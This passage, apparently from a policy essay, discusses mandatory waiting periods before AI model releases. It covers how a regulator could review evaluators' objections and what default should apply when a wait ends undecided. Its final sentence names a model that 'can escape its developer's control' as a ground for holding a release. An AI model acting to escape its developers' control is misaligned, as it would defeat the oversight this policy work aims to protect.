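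Developers are already considering fixed waits for another purpose. Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, though they stress how uncertain this is. Neither wait depends on an objection or would delay a public release. But a company that can plan around a two-week wait in its own research could probably plan around a one-week wait before a launch.

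The wait would be more useful if a regulator received the objection at the start. The regulator could dismiss a weak objection, ask for a repair or extend the wait, so the evaluator's mistakes would matter less than if the evaluator had a veto. The EU's AI Office can order a recall after a release, but a regulator that received the objection earlier could act while the developer could still change the model easily.

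The law would also have to settle what happens if the wait ends before the regulator has decided. If the release goes ahead, an understaffed regulator will miss dangerous models. If the model stays on hold, the same regulator could block releases for months without giving a reason. One compromise is to let releases proceed by default unless the evaluator has found that the model substantially helps with mass-casualty weapons or can escape its developer's control.
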